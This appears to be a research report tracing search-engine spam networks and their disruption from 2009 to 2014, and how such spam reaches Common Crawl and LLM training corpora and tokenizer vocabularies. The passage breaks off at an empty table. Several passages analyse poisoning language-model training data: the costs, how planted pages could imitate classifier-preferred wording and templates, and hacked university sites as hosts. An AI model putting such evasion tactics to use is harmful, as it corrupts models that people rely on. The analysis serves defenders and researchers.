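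Ntoulas and colleagues had also trained software on human labels, but their judges decided only whether a page was spam, while Google's raters judged whether a site deserved trust. This allowed Google's software to penalise pages that broke no rule, but it also made the software's mistakes harder to define, because reasonable people disagree about which sites are useful.

Google checked Panda against data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. The change affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains. Google had not used the extension data to design the change, so this is good evidence that Panda caught sites that many people disliked. It doesn't show how many decent sites also fell. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* reports that some smaller sites, some with many advertisements, had trouble appearing in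 results.

Google extended the change to English-language searches worldwide in April. Google (2011) said this version went further into the "long tail" of low-quality sites and, where it had high confidence, considered which sites people blocked. The new signals affected about 2% of US searches. In August Google applied Panda to most other languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of searches, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

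Moore and colleagues were already collecting search results when Google released its Panda update, so they could measure its effect from outside the company. Before the update, 3.1% of Google's top ten results for trending terms led to sites made for advertising. A month later the share had settled at 0.47%. Estimated visits to these sites from Google fell by 47%, while those from Yahoo and Bing rose by 11%. The sites' estimated combined income dropped from $106,000 to $74,000 a month.

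Panda may not explain all of this, because the share of such sites in Yahoo's top ten also fell, from 2.0% to 0.56%, and Yahoo had a different ranking system. The later figures cover only about six weeks, which is too short to show whether the operators adapted.

### What happened to Demand Media

The press expected Panda to hit eHow. The Los Angeles Times article *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gave eHow as an example of a content farm, though Google had named no sites. According to Nieman Lab, the February change largely spared Demand Media, and eHow's traffic fell sharply only after the April update. Demand Media also reported a substantial reduction in visits from Google, which it attributed mainly to a decline at eHow that began in the second quarter of 2011.

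Investors reacted strongly. Demand Media sold its shares at $17 in January 2011. They reached $27.38 in the second quarter and fell as low as $5.24 in the fourth.

The company's revenue held up much better than its share price. Revenue from content and media rose by 34% in 2011, and views of its own sites rose by 26%. Calculated from the company's percentages, eHow's revenue grew from about $63 million to about $101 million. Annual totals don't show changes within the year, and the company made four acquisitions in 2011, but its revenue did not collapse. Revenue per thousand views rose by 13%, and Google still supplied 54% of eHow's views over the year. Nieman Lab reports that revenue declined in 2013 and that the company blamed Google.

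The net loss grew to $18.5 million in 2011, partly because of Panda and partly because stock-based pay rose by $19 million. A more direct effect of Panda was a $5.9 million charge for content that the company took offline in the last quarter, after it had begun changing how it produced articles.

Nearly five years passed between the purchase of eHow in May 2006 and the April 2011 update that demoted it. For much of that time Google may not have regarded the articles as a serious problem. It wrote in February 2011 that it had been working on low-quality sites for "more than a year", which dates the effort to around the time of the Wired profile. Google had good reason to protect its results and could see which pages people visited, but it still took more than a year to act on a business that the national press had already described in detail.

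### The articles after the demotion

Panda changed the order of Google's results but did not remove pages from the web. Even after Demand Media removed some articles, eHow alone had more than three million in early 2012, more than the company's whole library in mid-2010. People and crawlers could still open these articles at their web addresses.

Common Crawl's first three years overlapped with the period when content farms ranked highest. Its crawler favours well-linked sites, and a lower Google ranking does not remove the links a site already has, so Google's demotion of eHow would have done little to keep it out of the crawl.

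Paying writers would have made it expensive to poison a model with such pages. In the invented example, 56,000 published pages at ten cents each cost $5,600. At Demand Media's rate, they would have cost about $840,000. But edited articles might survive filtering far more often. If half of them did, getting 1,000 documents into the corpus would require only 2,000 articles, at a cost of $30,000. Zhang and colleagues' much larger dose, two million surviving pages in a trillion-token corpus, would have matched the size of Demand Media's entire library in 2010 and cost at least $30 million in writers' fees. Software can now write the articles, which makes writers' fees the easiest part of that cost to cut.

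## Covert spam networks and what disrupted them, 2009–2014

Demand Media published under its own name and earned money from ordinary advertisers. People selling prescription drugs without a prescription, counterfeit handbags or fake security software could do neither. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) reports that Google once accepted advertisements from unlicensed pharmacies, but tightened its checks after paying $500 million to settle a US Justice Department case over them. These sellers therefore relied on unpaid search results, which they filled using networks of sites whose ownership they hid. Researchers measured the networks from outside while search companies, brand owners and police tried to shut them down, so the record of how quickly the operators recovered is fairly detailed.

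### Borrowed reputations

A private blog network is a set of blogs that look independent but belong to one owner, who uses them to link to his own sites or his clients'. It is a link farm designed to evade the detection tests of 2004, so the blogs sit on different servers, have different designs and contain readable articles. Owners often bought lapsed domain names because old links still pointed to them.

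Link brokers paid the owners of established sites to link to their clients' sites. The clients did not have to build anything, and under PageRank a single link from a prominent page could count for more than links from a hundred farm pages. Google's rules forbade buying links to raise a site's ranking, but a paid link looks the same as one an editor chose freely, so outsiders can seldom count paid links.

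Hackers exploited the reputation of other people's sites. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues analyzed one attack that affected more than 5,000 web domains, generated large numbers of fake pages about trending searches, and drew over 81,000 visits.

*Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2011) describes attacks in which code on a hacked site treated three kinds of visitor differently. A search engine's crawler received the original page with many added links to sites the attacker was promoting. A person who clicked through from a search for a drug was sent to a pharmacy, often through an intermediate site. Anyone else, including the site's owner, saw the normal page.

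University sites were especially valuable to the attackers. Addresses ending in .edu made up 6% of the hacked domains, but 35% when the researchers weighted each domain by how often and how high it appeared in search results. TrustRank would have been little help, because it took its trusted seed sites from such institutions.

Whether a public archive stored spam from a hacked site depended on how the attacker's code recognised crawlers. *Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013) describes a botnet of hacked websites under one operator's control. Later versions of the botnet's software checked whether a visitor's network address belonged to Google's crawler, and sent only that crawler the spam, which it assembled from reworded search snippets and images. Common Crawl's crawler would have received the clean page.

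Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods often used a different trick. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) describes pages that sent the same code to everyone, then loaded a shop over the page in the visitor's browser. Crawlers that did not run the code read only text stuffed with keywords. An archive that stores the raw response would have kept that text, so the amount of spam in search results is a poor guide to the amount that reached an archive.

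### How much of the results page they held

To measure the drug trade, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin sent Google 218 drug-related queries every day and saved up to 64 results for each. A program then visited every result, posing as a person who had clicked on it in Google, and recorded whether it led to a different site. Between April and October 2010, 32% of the distinct addresses they collected redirected the program to another site. The results included 2,129 illicit pharmacies and nine legitimate ones.

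The researchers counted any redirect to another site as an attack, which could have wrongly included some sites. However, 93% of the redirecting sites either had a drug name in the chain of addresses or led to the same place as at least ten others.

Leontiadis and colleagues' 2014 study extended the measurements to September 2013. Redirecting pages rose from around 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, then declined. Google had limited the number of automated searches in the meantime, so the team resampled its older data to make the periods comparable. As a result, the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. The team also found that redirects dominated the results for harmless searches such as "prozac side effects", so people looking for medical information encountered them too.

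The botnet didn't need many sites to get results like this. To study it, Wang and colleagues asked the owners of hacked sites for a copy of the injected code. After about 40 attempts one owner sent it, and the researchers learned from it how to find other members. From October 2011 to June 2012 the botnet had an average of 695 active sites, and 1,497 took part at some point, while botnets that send e-mail spam have tens to hundreds of thousands of machines.

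The researchers then looked for the same sites in search results they had collected in 2011. For ten days that April, this botnet accounted for 58% of the cloaked results they found in Google's trending searches.

The luxury-goods study covered 16 brands or product types, such as Louis Vuitton and watches. From November 2013 to July 2014, Wang and colleagues checked Google's top 100 results every day for 100 search terms per brand or product type. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, which led through 27,000 hacked or purpose-built domains to about 7,500 shops. At the peak, 31% to 42% of the results for the five most heavily targeted brands were poisoned.

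The shops looked independent but shared page templates. The researchers labelled 491 pages by hand according to who seemed to be running them, then trained a classifier on the pages' HTML. It assigned 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns. It was 86.8% accurate on labelled pages it had not seen, so some of these assignments are probably wrong.

A campaign's success did not depend much on its size. One campaign with 95 domains was prominent in results for Beats by Dre headphones from the start of 2014, competing with campaigns of 439 and 926 domains. A link or page on a well-regarded site mattered more than the number of sites a campaign had. That may not be true of a training corpus, where every document that survives filtering is just text.

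### Removing sites one at a time

The measures taken against these networks differed greatly in how quickly they worked and how much they cost the operators. The table draws on the botnet study, the luxury-goods study, and the two studies by Leontiadis and colleagues.

| Measure | How fast it acted | How operators replaced what they lost | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners cleaned hacked drug-trade sites | Median of about 30 days in 2010 and 15 by late 2013 | They hacked more sites, from about 1 per 100 search results to nearly 4 | The effort of breaking in again |
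| Google labelled luxury-goods results "hacked" | 13–32 days on average | They rarely needed to, since only 2.5% of poisoned results had the label | Very little |
| Brands seized shops' domain names | 48–68 days on average | 187 of 290 seized shops reopened elsewhere, within 7–15 days on average | A few dollars for each new domain |
| Google's Panda update lowered weak sites | Within a month, by about 2 percentage points | The share of redirecting drug results rose again from May 2011 | Not measured |
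| The market for fake antivirus software collapsed | Within weeks, in summer 2011 | The botnet's operator tried other scams, which paid less | Most of the botnet's activity |

Owners were slow to clean their sites because the sites looked normal to them. In the 2011 drug study, the median hacked site stayed in the results and kept redirecting for 47 days, and the median hacked .edu site did so for 113. Sites with a PageRank of 7 or more on Google's public ten-point scale lasted 153 days, against 17 for sites that scored zero. The study counts a site as clean once it drops out of the results, so prominent sites may have lasted longer partly because they stay in the results longer. Telling owners often made no difference. In the botnet study, Wang and colleagues wrote to nearly 70 owners, and seven removed the code.

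Google's "hacked" label mostly failed because Google normally labelled only a site's home page, while the pages that redirected visitors were often deeper in the site. Wang and colleagues calculate that labelling every poisoned page on the same sites would have covered 49% more results, but would still have left nearly all poisoned results unlabelled. People could also click straight through a labelled result.

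Google was quicker to flag sites that led to malware, and it put a warning page in front of them, but the botnet was faster. During the botnet's April 2011 surge, the average number of unflagged poisoned results for the same searches rose from 374 to 1,089 within 24 hours, while Google took more than 48 hours to start catching up. Most of the botnet's sites that sent visitors to scams did so for less than a week, so the first two days mattered far more to the operator than the rest of the month.

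Two firms acting for luxury brands seized almost 40,000 domain names through the US courts in about two years, but the researchers saw only 290 of the roughly 7,500 shops in their data (3.9%) lose their domains.

The costs also favoured the sellers. Court action cost 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain, which is probably why the brands sued in batches, usually months apart. A counterfeit handbag sold for about $250 and could cost as little as $20 to make, so the margin on one bag could pay for more than twenty domains at $10 each.

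The campaigns prepared for seizures. One shop selling counterfeit Chanel goods moved to a second domain at the end of June 2014, before its first was seized on 11 July, and did not lose a day's trade. In another campaign, the hacked sites began sending visitors to a replacement shop within 24 hours of a seizure. The seized shop's orders fell at once, but the three other shops that the researchers sampled from the campaign carried on as before.

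### Changing the ranking

Google could also act on all the sites at once by changing its ranking formula. Google's Panda update was aimed at thin articles, but it also reduced the share of drug results that redirected visitors by about 2.3 percentage points. But between April and June 2011 the share rose by a median of 15.5 points, and Leontiadis and colleagues infer that the attackers had found a way around the change. They compared short periods before and after a known date, and other things could have changed between April and June, but there is no sign that Panda had a lasting effect on the spam networks.

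On 24 April 2012, Google followed Panda with an update later called Penguin, which lowered the rank of sites that had risen through keyword stuffing or artificial links. It was the change aimed most directly at paid links and private blog networks. The study of the drug trade does not test Penguin's effect, and its data would not allow a clean test because the researchers had improved their crawler on 9 April to detect more kinds of redirect. Redirecting results kept growing until late 2012, so Penguin evidently did not stop the hackers.

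Penguin was probably much worse for a legitimate business that had bought links than for a pharmacy with a throwaway domain, which could move to a new one at little expense. A shop that had spent years building up its name couldn't abandon its domain when Google demoted it, and removing the links meant asking hundreds of site owners to take them down.

The spread of encrypted search may also have unintentionally hurt the hackers, whose code relied on browsers telling each website which search had brought the visitor there. Google began withholding this information in October 2011, with no visible effect on the attacks. Firefox, Safari and then Chrome moved to encrypted searches between July 2012 and January 2013, and the share of redirecting results levelled off and began to fall around the same time. Leontiadis and colleagues do not claim that the browsers caused the fall. Some of the trade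 moved to direct links to unlicensed pharmacies, which became more common as redirects became rarer.

Strong demotion in search results seems to reduce sales. To estimate orders, Wang and colleagues started purchases at the same shops each week and stopped before paying. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the difference between two order numbers gave the maximum number of orders placed in between. The largest campaign's poisoned results and orders both fell sharply in mid-December 2013, and its shops later stopped processing payments. The researchers don't know whether Google demoted the sites or the operator gave up.

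Another campaign kept hundreds of results in the top 100 during March 2014 but almost none in the top ten, and its orders stayed high. Pushing such sites off the first page would not necessarily have stopped the business.

### Money and shared servers

The fake antivirus market gives the clearest example of a network losing its income. The software pretended to find viruses and charged for removing them. From April 2011, the botnet sent most of its Windows visitors to sites selling this software. The market collapsed that summer, and the number of poisoned results fell substantially after June. From July to October, few of the botnet's sites redirected anyone.

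The operator then tried infecting visitors' computers, selling cheap software licences and selling clicks to an advertising network, but never returned to the same level of activity. This decline did not depend on cleaning up his hacked sites, many of which he still controlled months later.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to an FBI operation, but the headline of the article they cite, by the security journalist Brian Krebs, attributes it to a "credit card processing shakeup." Police action and the loss of payment services may both have contributed. We can't tell which mattered from a single botnet going quiet at the same time, or rule out that the operator had private reasons for stopping.

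Other evidence also suggests that payment was a weak point. *Click Trajectories* (2011) found that a few banks handled the payments for most of the goods advertised in e-mail spam. The luxury-goods researchers bought items from 16 shops in 12 campaigns, and all the payments went through three banks, two in China and one in Korea. Other banks may have been involved, since the sample was small. A seller can replace a domain in minutes but needs a bank's approval to open a new merchant account.

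Some of the networks' infrastructure was also centralized. The botnet's hacked sites all contacted one directory server to find out where to get their instructions. When it failed on 28 January 2012, the sites stopped responding to the researchers' crawler. In September 2012 the server's usual addresses stopped working, and the hacked sites looked for it at backup domain names that the operator had not registered. The researchers registered the names and received requests from 1,813 internet addresses in less than a month. A defender could have intercepted the network in the same way for the price of a few domains.

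In the drug trade, hacked pages often sent visitors to pharmacies through a small number of intermediate sites. On an average day from late 2011 to 2013, the researchers found about 900 hacked pages and 106 pharmacies but only 41 intermediaries. About a quarter of the hacked sites and more than half of the pharmacies did not use one. Defenders had paid the intermediaries little attention. Excluding sites that appeared for only a day, half of the intermediaries lasted more than 86 days, compared with 59 days for pharmacies and 34 for hacked sites.

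Most of the intermediaries ran on a few hosting networks, and only seven networks hosted more than ten of them every day. In 2013 an American cloud company seems to have stopped hosting them, and some moved to a network in the Netherlands. One company's refusal was therefore not enough to stop them, although moving an intermediary that serves dozens of hacked sites is harder than replacing one of the sites. Leontiadis and colleagues recommend that hosts and search engines act together, which nobody had tried at that scale when they wrote.

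The evidence that cutting off money works better than removing pages is good but comes from only a few cases. The evidence about shared servers is weaker and comes mostly from how concentrated they were.

### A poisoner with nothing to sell

All of these operators needed paying customers, but someone trying to change a model's output may not. A propagandist paid by a government takes no customer payments that a bank could refuse. A printer maker that plants false reviews does have customers, but it sells through ordinary shops, and a bank is unlikely to close its account over what some websites claim about a rival.

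A poisoner could still depend on money in other ways. An agency that plants claims for clients has to advertise and collect fees, as link brokers did, so investigators can pose as clients. Sites that are funded by advertising can lose it, and if hundreds of them have the same owner, as some AI content farms do, one company's refusal to place advertisements could affect them all.

Timing also favours the poisoner. A counterfeit shop earns money only while people can reach it, so removing it after two months loses the seller every later sale. A page meant for a training corpus only has to stay up until a crawler stores it, because Common Crawl's archived copies outlast the site. Labels after 13 days and seizures after 48 would often come too late. Hacked university sites would suit a poisoner well, because they tend to have many links, which Common Crawl's crawler favours, and their owners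 leave the intruder's pages up for months.

A model developer has an advantage that Google lacked, because nobody can add pages to an existing archive file, whereas spammers could replace a lost site while Google was still looking for the next one. The developer can search the file for months and, if one planted page reveals a network, remove all the others at once. The luxury-goods classifier similarly grouped shops by their templates, but it needed the pages' HTML code, which text extraction discards. A developer would therefore have to run such a check on the raw files before building the corpus. A careful poisoner could also pay more per page for varied templates, as the owners of private blog networks did.

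## Web archives become training corpora, and the spam found in them, 2008–2026

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies a copy of the web like those that only large search engines then had. He had earlier co-founded the company that developed AdSense and had worked at Google after it bought the company. The archive was a little-known research project until OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in 2020, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation. More than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl.

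Baack examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Most of their developers took a version that someone else had filtered, so a kind of spam that one popular filter missed could end up in many models.

### How the crawler picks its pages

A crawler that only follows links picks up a lot of link spam. Common Crawl first addressed this in 2012, when the search engine blekko gave it search data to help its crawler avoid spam. From 2013 to 2016, according to Baack, lists of addresses donated by blekko and others were Common Crawl's main source of new pages. IBM bought blekko in 2015, and the donations dwindled.

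Common Crawl then began to rank domains itself by harmonic centrality. The score of a domain v is:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

The sum runs over every other domain u, and d(u, v) is the number of links on the shortest path from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to v adds nothing.

Suppose the web has only five domains. A forum links to a blog, the blog and a university link to a newspaper, and the newspaper links to a site that reviews printers.

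| Domain | One link away | Two links away | Three links away | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Blog, university | Forum | None | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| Printer site | Newspaper | Blog, university | Forum | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.33 |
| Blog | Forum | None | None | 1 |
| University | None | None | None | 0 |
| Forum | None | None | None | 0 |

The printer site's only incoming link is from the newspaper, yet it scores almost as high. Every domain that can reach the newspaper can reach the printer site in one more step, and an extra step never reduces a domain's contribution by more than half. A single link from any domain therefore gives a site a score of at least half that domain's own score, plus 1.

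This makes the link farms of 2004 much less effective. Because each domain counts once, a million pages on one domain add no more than a single page. A spammer who registers 1,000 domains and links them to a target adds 1,000 to its score. But if 100,000 domains link directly to a newspaper, one link from that newspaper adds at least 50,001. The newspaper can also link to thousands of sites without passing on less to each, whereas PageRank divides a page's score among its links. A spammer could therefore gain a lot from a bought link or a hacked university page.

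Common Crawl's staff consider harmonic centrality better at avoiding spam than other measures, but Baack does not report a test of this. A high score does not guarantee that the crawler will visit a page. Common Crawl picks pages from a database that held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. It adjusts each score according to when it last fetched the page, then raises or lowers the threshold until the crawl reaches a fixed size. Domains with higher scores get more pages into the crawl, but Common Crawl never copies a whole site, not even Wikipedia. About half of the addresses in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one, so a page on a prominent site gets many chances to enter the archive.

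The crawler doesn't run a page's scripts, so text that appears only after a script has run is missing from the archive.

### Spam that stays in the archive

In 2011 Common Crawl wrote that it was unsure whether to remove spam at all, since somebody building a spam filter would need examples. Its staff now treat avoiding spam as a priority, partly because some operators fill parked domains with junk pages that link to one another, and a crawler that enters such a network can spend most of its time there. Baack reports that spam is the only problem staff handle manually during a crawl. They also limit the size of each crawl because a much larger one would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk.

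These measures affect what enters the archive. Common Crawl's director told Baack that removing pages from it is the wrong way to change a language model's behavior, and that the data's users should do the filtering. Publishers sometimes press for removal, as the New York Times did with its articles. But nobody has a copyright reason to request the removal of a casino's doorway pages, and the casino has no reason to want them removed.

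Developers choose which crawls to use, which limits the effect of old spam that remains in the archives. Baack found that most models built since 2020 relied on crawls from 2017 onwards, so their training data would not include a page that disappeared in 2014. But some corpora go back further. Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, includes pages crawled in 2013.

Many pages in the archive also contain little usable text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Common Crawl saved 194.9 billion copies of pages from January 2019 to August 2026, and that only 58% of them contained at least 500 characters of main text.

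### Rules and reference texts, 2019–2021

Developers have since replaced the filters of this period as complete recipes, but later pipelines still use many of their rules.

Google built C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) in 2019. Its filters kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which removed menus and most lists of keywords. They also dropped any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms, which removed much of the English-language pornography. Spam written in full sentences passed if it avoided the listed words. Baack notes that the word list also removed harmless pages from gay and transgender communities.

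Facebook's CCNet, from the same year, scored each page by its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

N is the number of tokens on the page, and p is the probability the model gave each one. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. CCNet used a simple model trained on Wikipedia, so text that read like an encyclopaedia had a low perplexity. Ntoulas and colleagues had used almost the same calculation in 2006 and found spam at both ends of the range. Keeping only pages with the lowest perplexity removes pages of random words but leaves bland text assembled from stock phrases.

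OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 to distinguish curated text, including Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to, from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page with probability (2 − s)^−9. The chance of being kept was 42% for a page that scored 0.9, 2.6% for one that scored 0.5, and 1 in 512 for one that scored 0. OpenAI deliberately kept some low-scoring pages to include unusual text. Spam that looked nothing like the curated text was therefore very unlikely to be kept, but a spammer with 100,000 such pages could expect about 200 to get through before deduplication.

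The non-profit EleutherAI built a similar classifier for Pile-CC, the Common Crawl portion of its training corpus. Its reference text came from pages that had received at least three upvotes on Reddit by April 2020. Like TrustRank, the classifier started from pages that people had endorsed, but it favored pages with similar wording instead of following links. Anybody could therefore get a page through by imitating the wording of upvoted pages. EleutherAI also adjusted the threshold to get as much text as it needed, so whether a mediocre page survived depended partly on the intended size of the corpus.

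DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, published in 2021, kept a page only if it had between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two very common English words such as "the" and "of". Other rules removed pages on which repeated lines or phrases made up a large part of the text. These rules are strict on word lists and repetition, which compression also detected in 2006, but they easily allow an average word length of 8 letters, one of the warning signs of spam that Ntoulas and colleagues found.

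Nearly all these pipelines also removed duplicates. To find near-duplicates, a program breaks each page into overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs that two pages share by the number of distinct runs across both. Two 400-word doorway pages might differ only in the name of a town, which each mentions six times. With runs of five words, each page has 396 runs, and the town's name appears in 30 of them. The pages share 366 runs out of 426, a similarity of 0.86. Developers commonly treat pages with a similarity above about 0.7 or 0.8 as duplicates, so they would keep only one of the two. If somebody rewrote the second page in different words, the similarity would fall close to zero and both would stay.

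### Classifiers that grade pages, 2024–2026

Pipelines in 2024 kept the older rules and added classifiers meant to recognise useful text. Newer classifiers exist, but those used for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, both from that year, are still the best documented. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes how both work. For FineWeb-Edu, the AI company Hugging Face had a large language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. The DCLM classifier uses single words and pairs of words to score text by how closely it resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

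Wettig and colleagues tested the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same data. Rules and deduplication first reduced 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to 200 billion. Each classifier then ranked the remaining pages, and the researchers kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 29 billion tokens, 1.8% of the original text. They trained small models on each selection and measured average accuracy on nine question-answering tests. The model trained on unselected text scored 51.6%, compared with 54.2% for FineWeb-Edu's selection and 55.1% for DCLM's.

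They also measured how much of the gain came from choosing the right kinds of page rather than the best pages of each kind. They sorted the text into 24 topics and 24 formats, then drew random pages in the same mix that each classifier had selected. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu mostly selects kinds of page, such as science articles and tutorials, so a spammer might pass it by choosing a suitable subject and layout. DCLM depends more on the wording of each page, which is harder to guess but can still be imitated, because the style it scores highly is close to that of a chatbot.

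Neither classifier was designed to detect spam. DCLM kept far more text about games than the other selections that Wettig and colleagues compared, and their definition of games includes gambling. Most of this text may be about video games, but a classifier trained to recognise a conversational style would not necessarily reject a casino's friendly guide to blackjack.

Dolma 3 combines the two approaches. Its developers filter pages with rules, remove duplicates, label each remaining page by topic and quality, and then take more from some groups than from others. Spam that passes the rules still competes with other pages on its topic for a place, though a well-written article on an obscure subject may face little competition.

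Commercial developers may filter more strictly, but they publish much less about their methods. Baack notes that OpenAI did not disclose the training data for GPT-4, and Meta did not disclose it for Llama 2. Public knowledge about filtering therefore comes mostly from open corpora.

### What the audits counted

Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021, after its release, and found text that C4's filtering rules could not recognise as machine-made. Baack, citing their work, reports that the corpus contained thousands of Japanese patents machine-translated into English. The patents were not spam, but they passed the filters because they had full sentences, normal punctuation and no obscene words. Machine-translated spam could have passed for the same reasons.

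Wettig and colleagues made it possible to count spam in a filtered corpus directly. One of the 24 formats they used to classify pages is "Spam / Ads", which covers pages that consist mainly of spam, keyword stuffing or short advertisements, or that have no apparent purpose. They had a large language model label 100,000 pages, then trained a small classifier on most of them so that it could label a whole corpus with little computation. The classifier takes a page's text and address as input, but not its code or links, so it cannot use most of the evidence that the researchers of 2004 relied on.

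The small classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of pages, and on 80.5% in the format where it did worst. These figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. In a hypothetical case where 2% of pages were spam and the classifier also labelled 1% of the other pages as spam, about a third of the pages in its spam category would be there by mistake. A small spam share therefore needs to be checked by hand before anyone relies on it.

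The definition also leaves out most of what content farms published. Under this scheme, an eHow article about descaling a kettle is a tutorial. The scheme's own example of a tutorial is a page from WikiHow, a similar how-to site. Both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM increase the share of tutorials, and when Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mix for one common test, the result contained many more tutorials than the original text. Developers therefore now seek out the format that Demand Media mass-produced. A corpus could have very little text labelled as spam and still contain a great deal from content farms.

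Counting sites instead would avoid this problem, and the data needed is now public. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides statistics on the domains in 96 Common Crawl snapshots and the URLs of pages in three corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. A researcher could take a list of domains from an old study of link farms or counterfeit shops and see how many reached the archive and how many passed each corpus's filters. A poisoner would face an easier test than this old spam did, because a poisoner could design pages to pass the filters.

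Spotting a particular site without such a list would be difficult. In the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, about 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 pages each, and 14.7 million had fewer. A propaganda site with a few hundred articles would be among the 14.7 million.

### Machine-written text in the crawl

Researchers can estimate the amount of AI-written text in the archive more precisely than the amount of spam, because they can use pages from before 2022 to measure how often a detector is wrong. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* is based on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. Two detectors scored the English pages and one scored the rest.

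A detector's raw count can be badly misleading. If p is the true share of AI-written pages, s the share of those that the detector catches, and e the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake, then the share it flags is:

f = p × s + (1 − p) × e

which gives:

p = (f − e)/(s − e)

The main detector flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period that mixed English with another language. On English pages, it caught about 72% of fully AI-written text. If it flagged 25% of English pages, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 30%, whereas if it flagged 28.5% of mixed-language pages, the true share would be zero. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different languages, page lengths and types of site.

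A commercial detector also supported the conclusion that the early flags were mistakes. It examined 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages and flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 pages that the main detector had marked in the same sample.

By this method, about 24% of pages with enough text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026 (range 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

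The share of pages containing AI text varies widely by type of site. The researchers divided domains into six groups by PageRank. In the top group, a few hundred domains such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom group, which holds nine-tenths of all domains, 27.5% did. The share was about 29.5% for .com pages and roughly 6% for .edu and .gov pages. The two lowest groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase since December 2021, mostly because a larger share of their pages contained AI text and only slightly because they made up more of the crawl.

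Estimates for languages other than English are less reliable, and the figure of 17% for non-English pages could be well off. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in the non-English test set, which used text from 2023 models and included no French, Spanish or Japanese.

These figures include honest pages edited with a chatbot, so they do not measure spam. They also describe the raw crawl, and no filter discussed above was designed to remove AI writing. Fluent text passes the rules on punctuation, word length and repetition. A classifier that prefers text resembling GPT-4 conversations might even raise the share of AI writing, although the study did not follow the pages through filtering.

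### Gambling and pornography in GPT-4o's vocabulary

The clearest evidence that spam affected a widely used model comes from Chinese text. In 2024 the researcher Tianle Cai pointed out that the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o contained many phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the whole vocabulary in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*.

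A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens that text can be split into. Developers usually build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units of text, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A phrase of four Chinese characters becomes a single token only if it occurs extremely often in the text used to build the vocabulary. Spammers who repeat a betting site's name across thousands of pages can therefore get that name into the vocabulary without trying to.

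GPT-4o has about 1,660 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. Zhang and colleagues, with a team of 12 Chinese speakers, judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be polluted.

| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Example in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% | "everyday lottery" |
| Pornography | 219 | 13.2% | "green grass" |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% | "watch online" |
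| Oddities | 34 | 2.1% | "leave something for the master" |
| Unofficial game servers | 14 | 0.8% | "legend private server" |

"Green grass" is also the name of a well-known pornographic program, so the labellers could not classify the phrase by its words alone. In doubtful cases they searched Google for the phrase and counted it as polluted if at least three of the first five results led to pornography or gambling. This test depends on which sites use a phrase, so it may have counted some harmless expressions that spammers had taken over. Some of the video phrases, such as "watch online", could equally come from legitimate sites, but gambling and pornography alone make up 41% of the long Chinese tokens.

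OpenAI reused this vocabulary in later models, including o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and, in August 2025, GPT-5 and its open model gpt-oss. Its earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had no polluted Chinese tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest their training text may have been cleaner. But the earlier vocabulary was only about half the size and had less room for long Chinese phrases, so the training text could have contained the spam without producing polluted tokens.

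The researchers used software to label the vocabularies of other companies' models, which gave less reliable results. The software found almost no pollution in DeepSeek's vocabulary. It labeled only 17 tokens as polluted, including "sexual disease" and "play game", which any health or games site might use.

### What the models do with these tokens

Zhang and colleagues used two tasks to test whether the models understood the tokens. In one, a model had to explain a phrase, and DeepSeek-V3, a different company's model, judged the explanation. In the other, the model only had to repeat the phrase exactly.

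| Model | Explained ordinary tokens | Explained polluted tokens | Repeated ordinary tokens | Repeated polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
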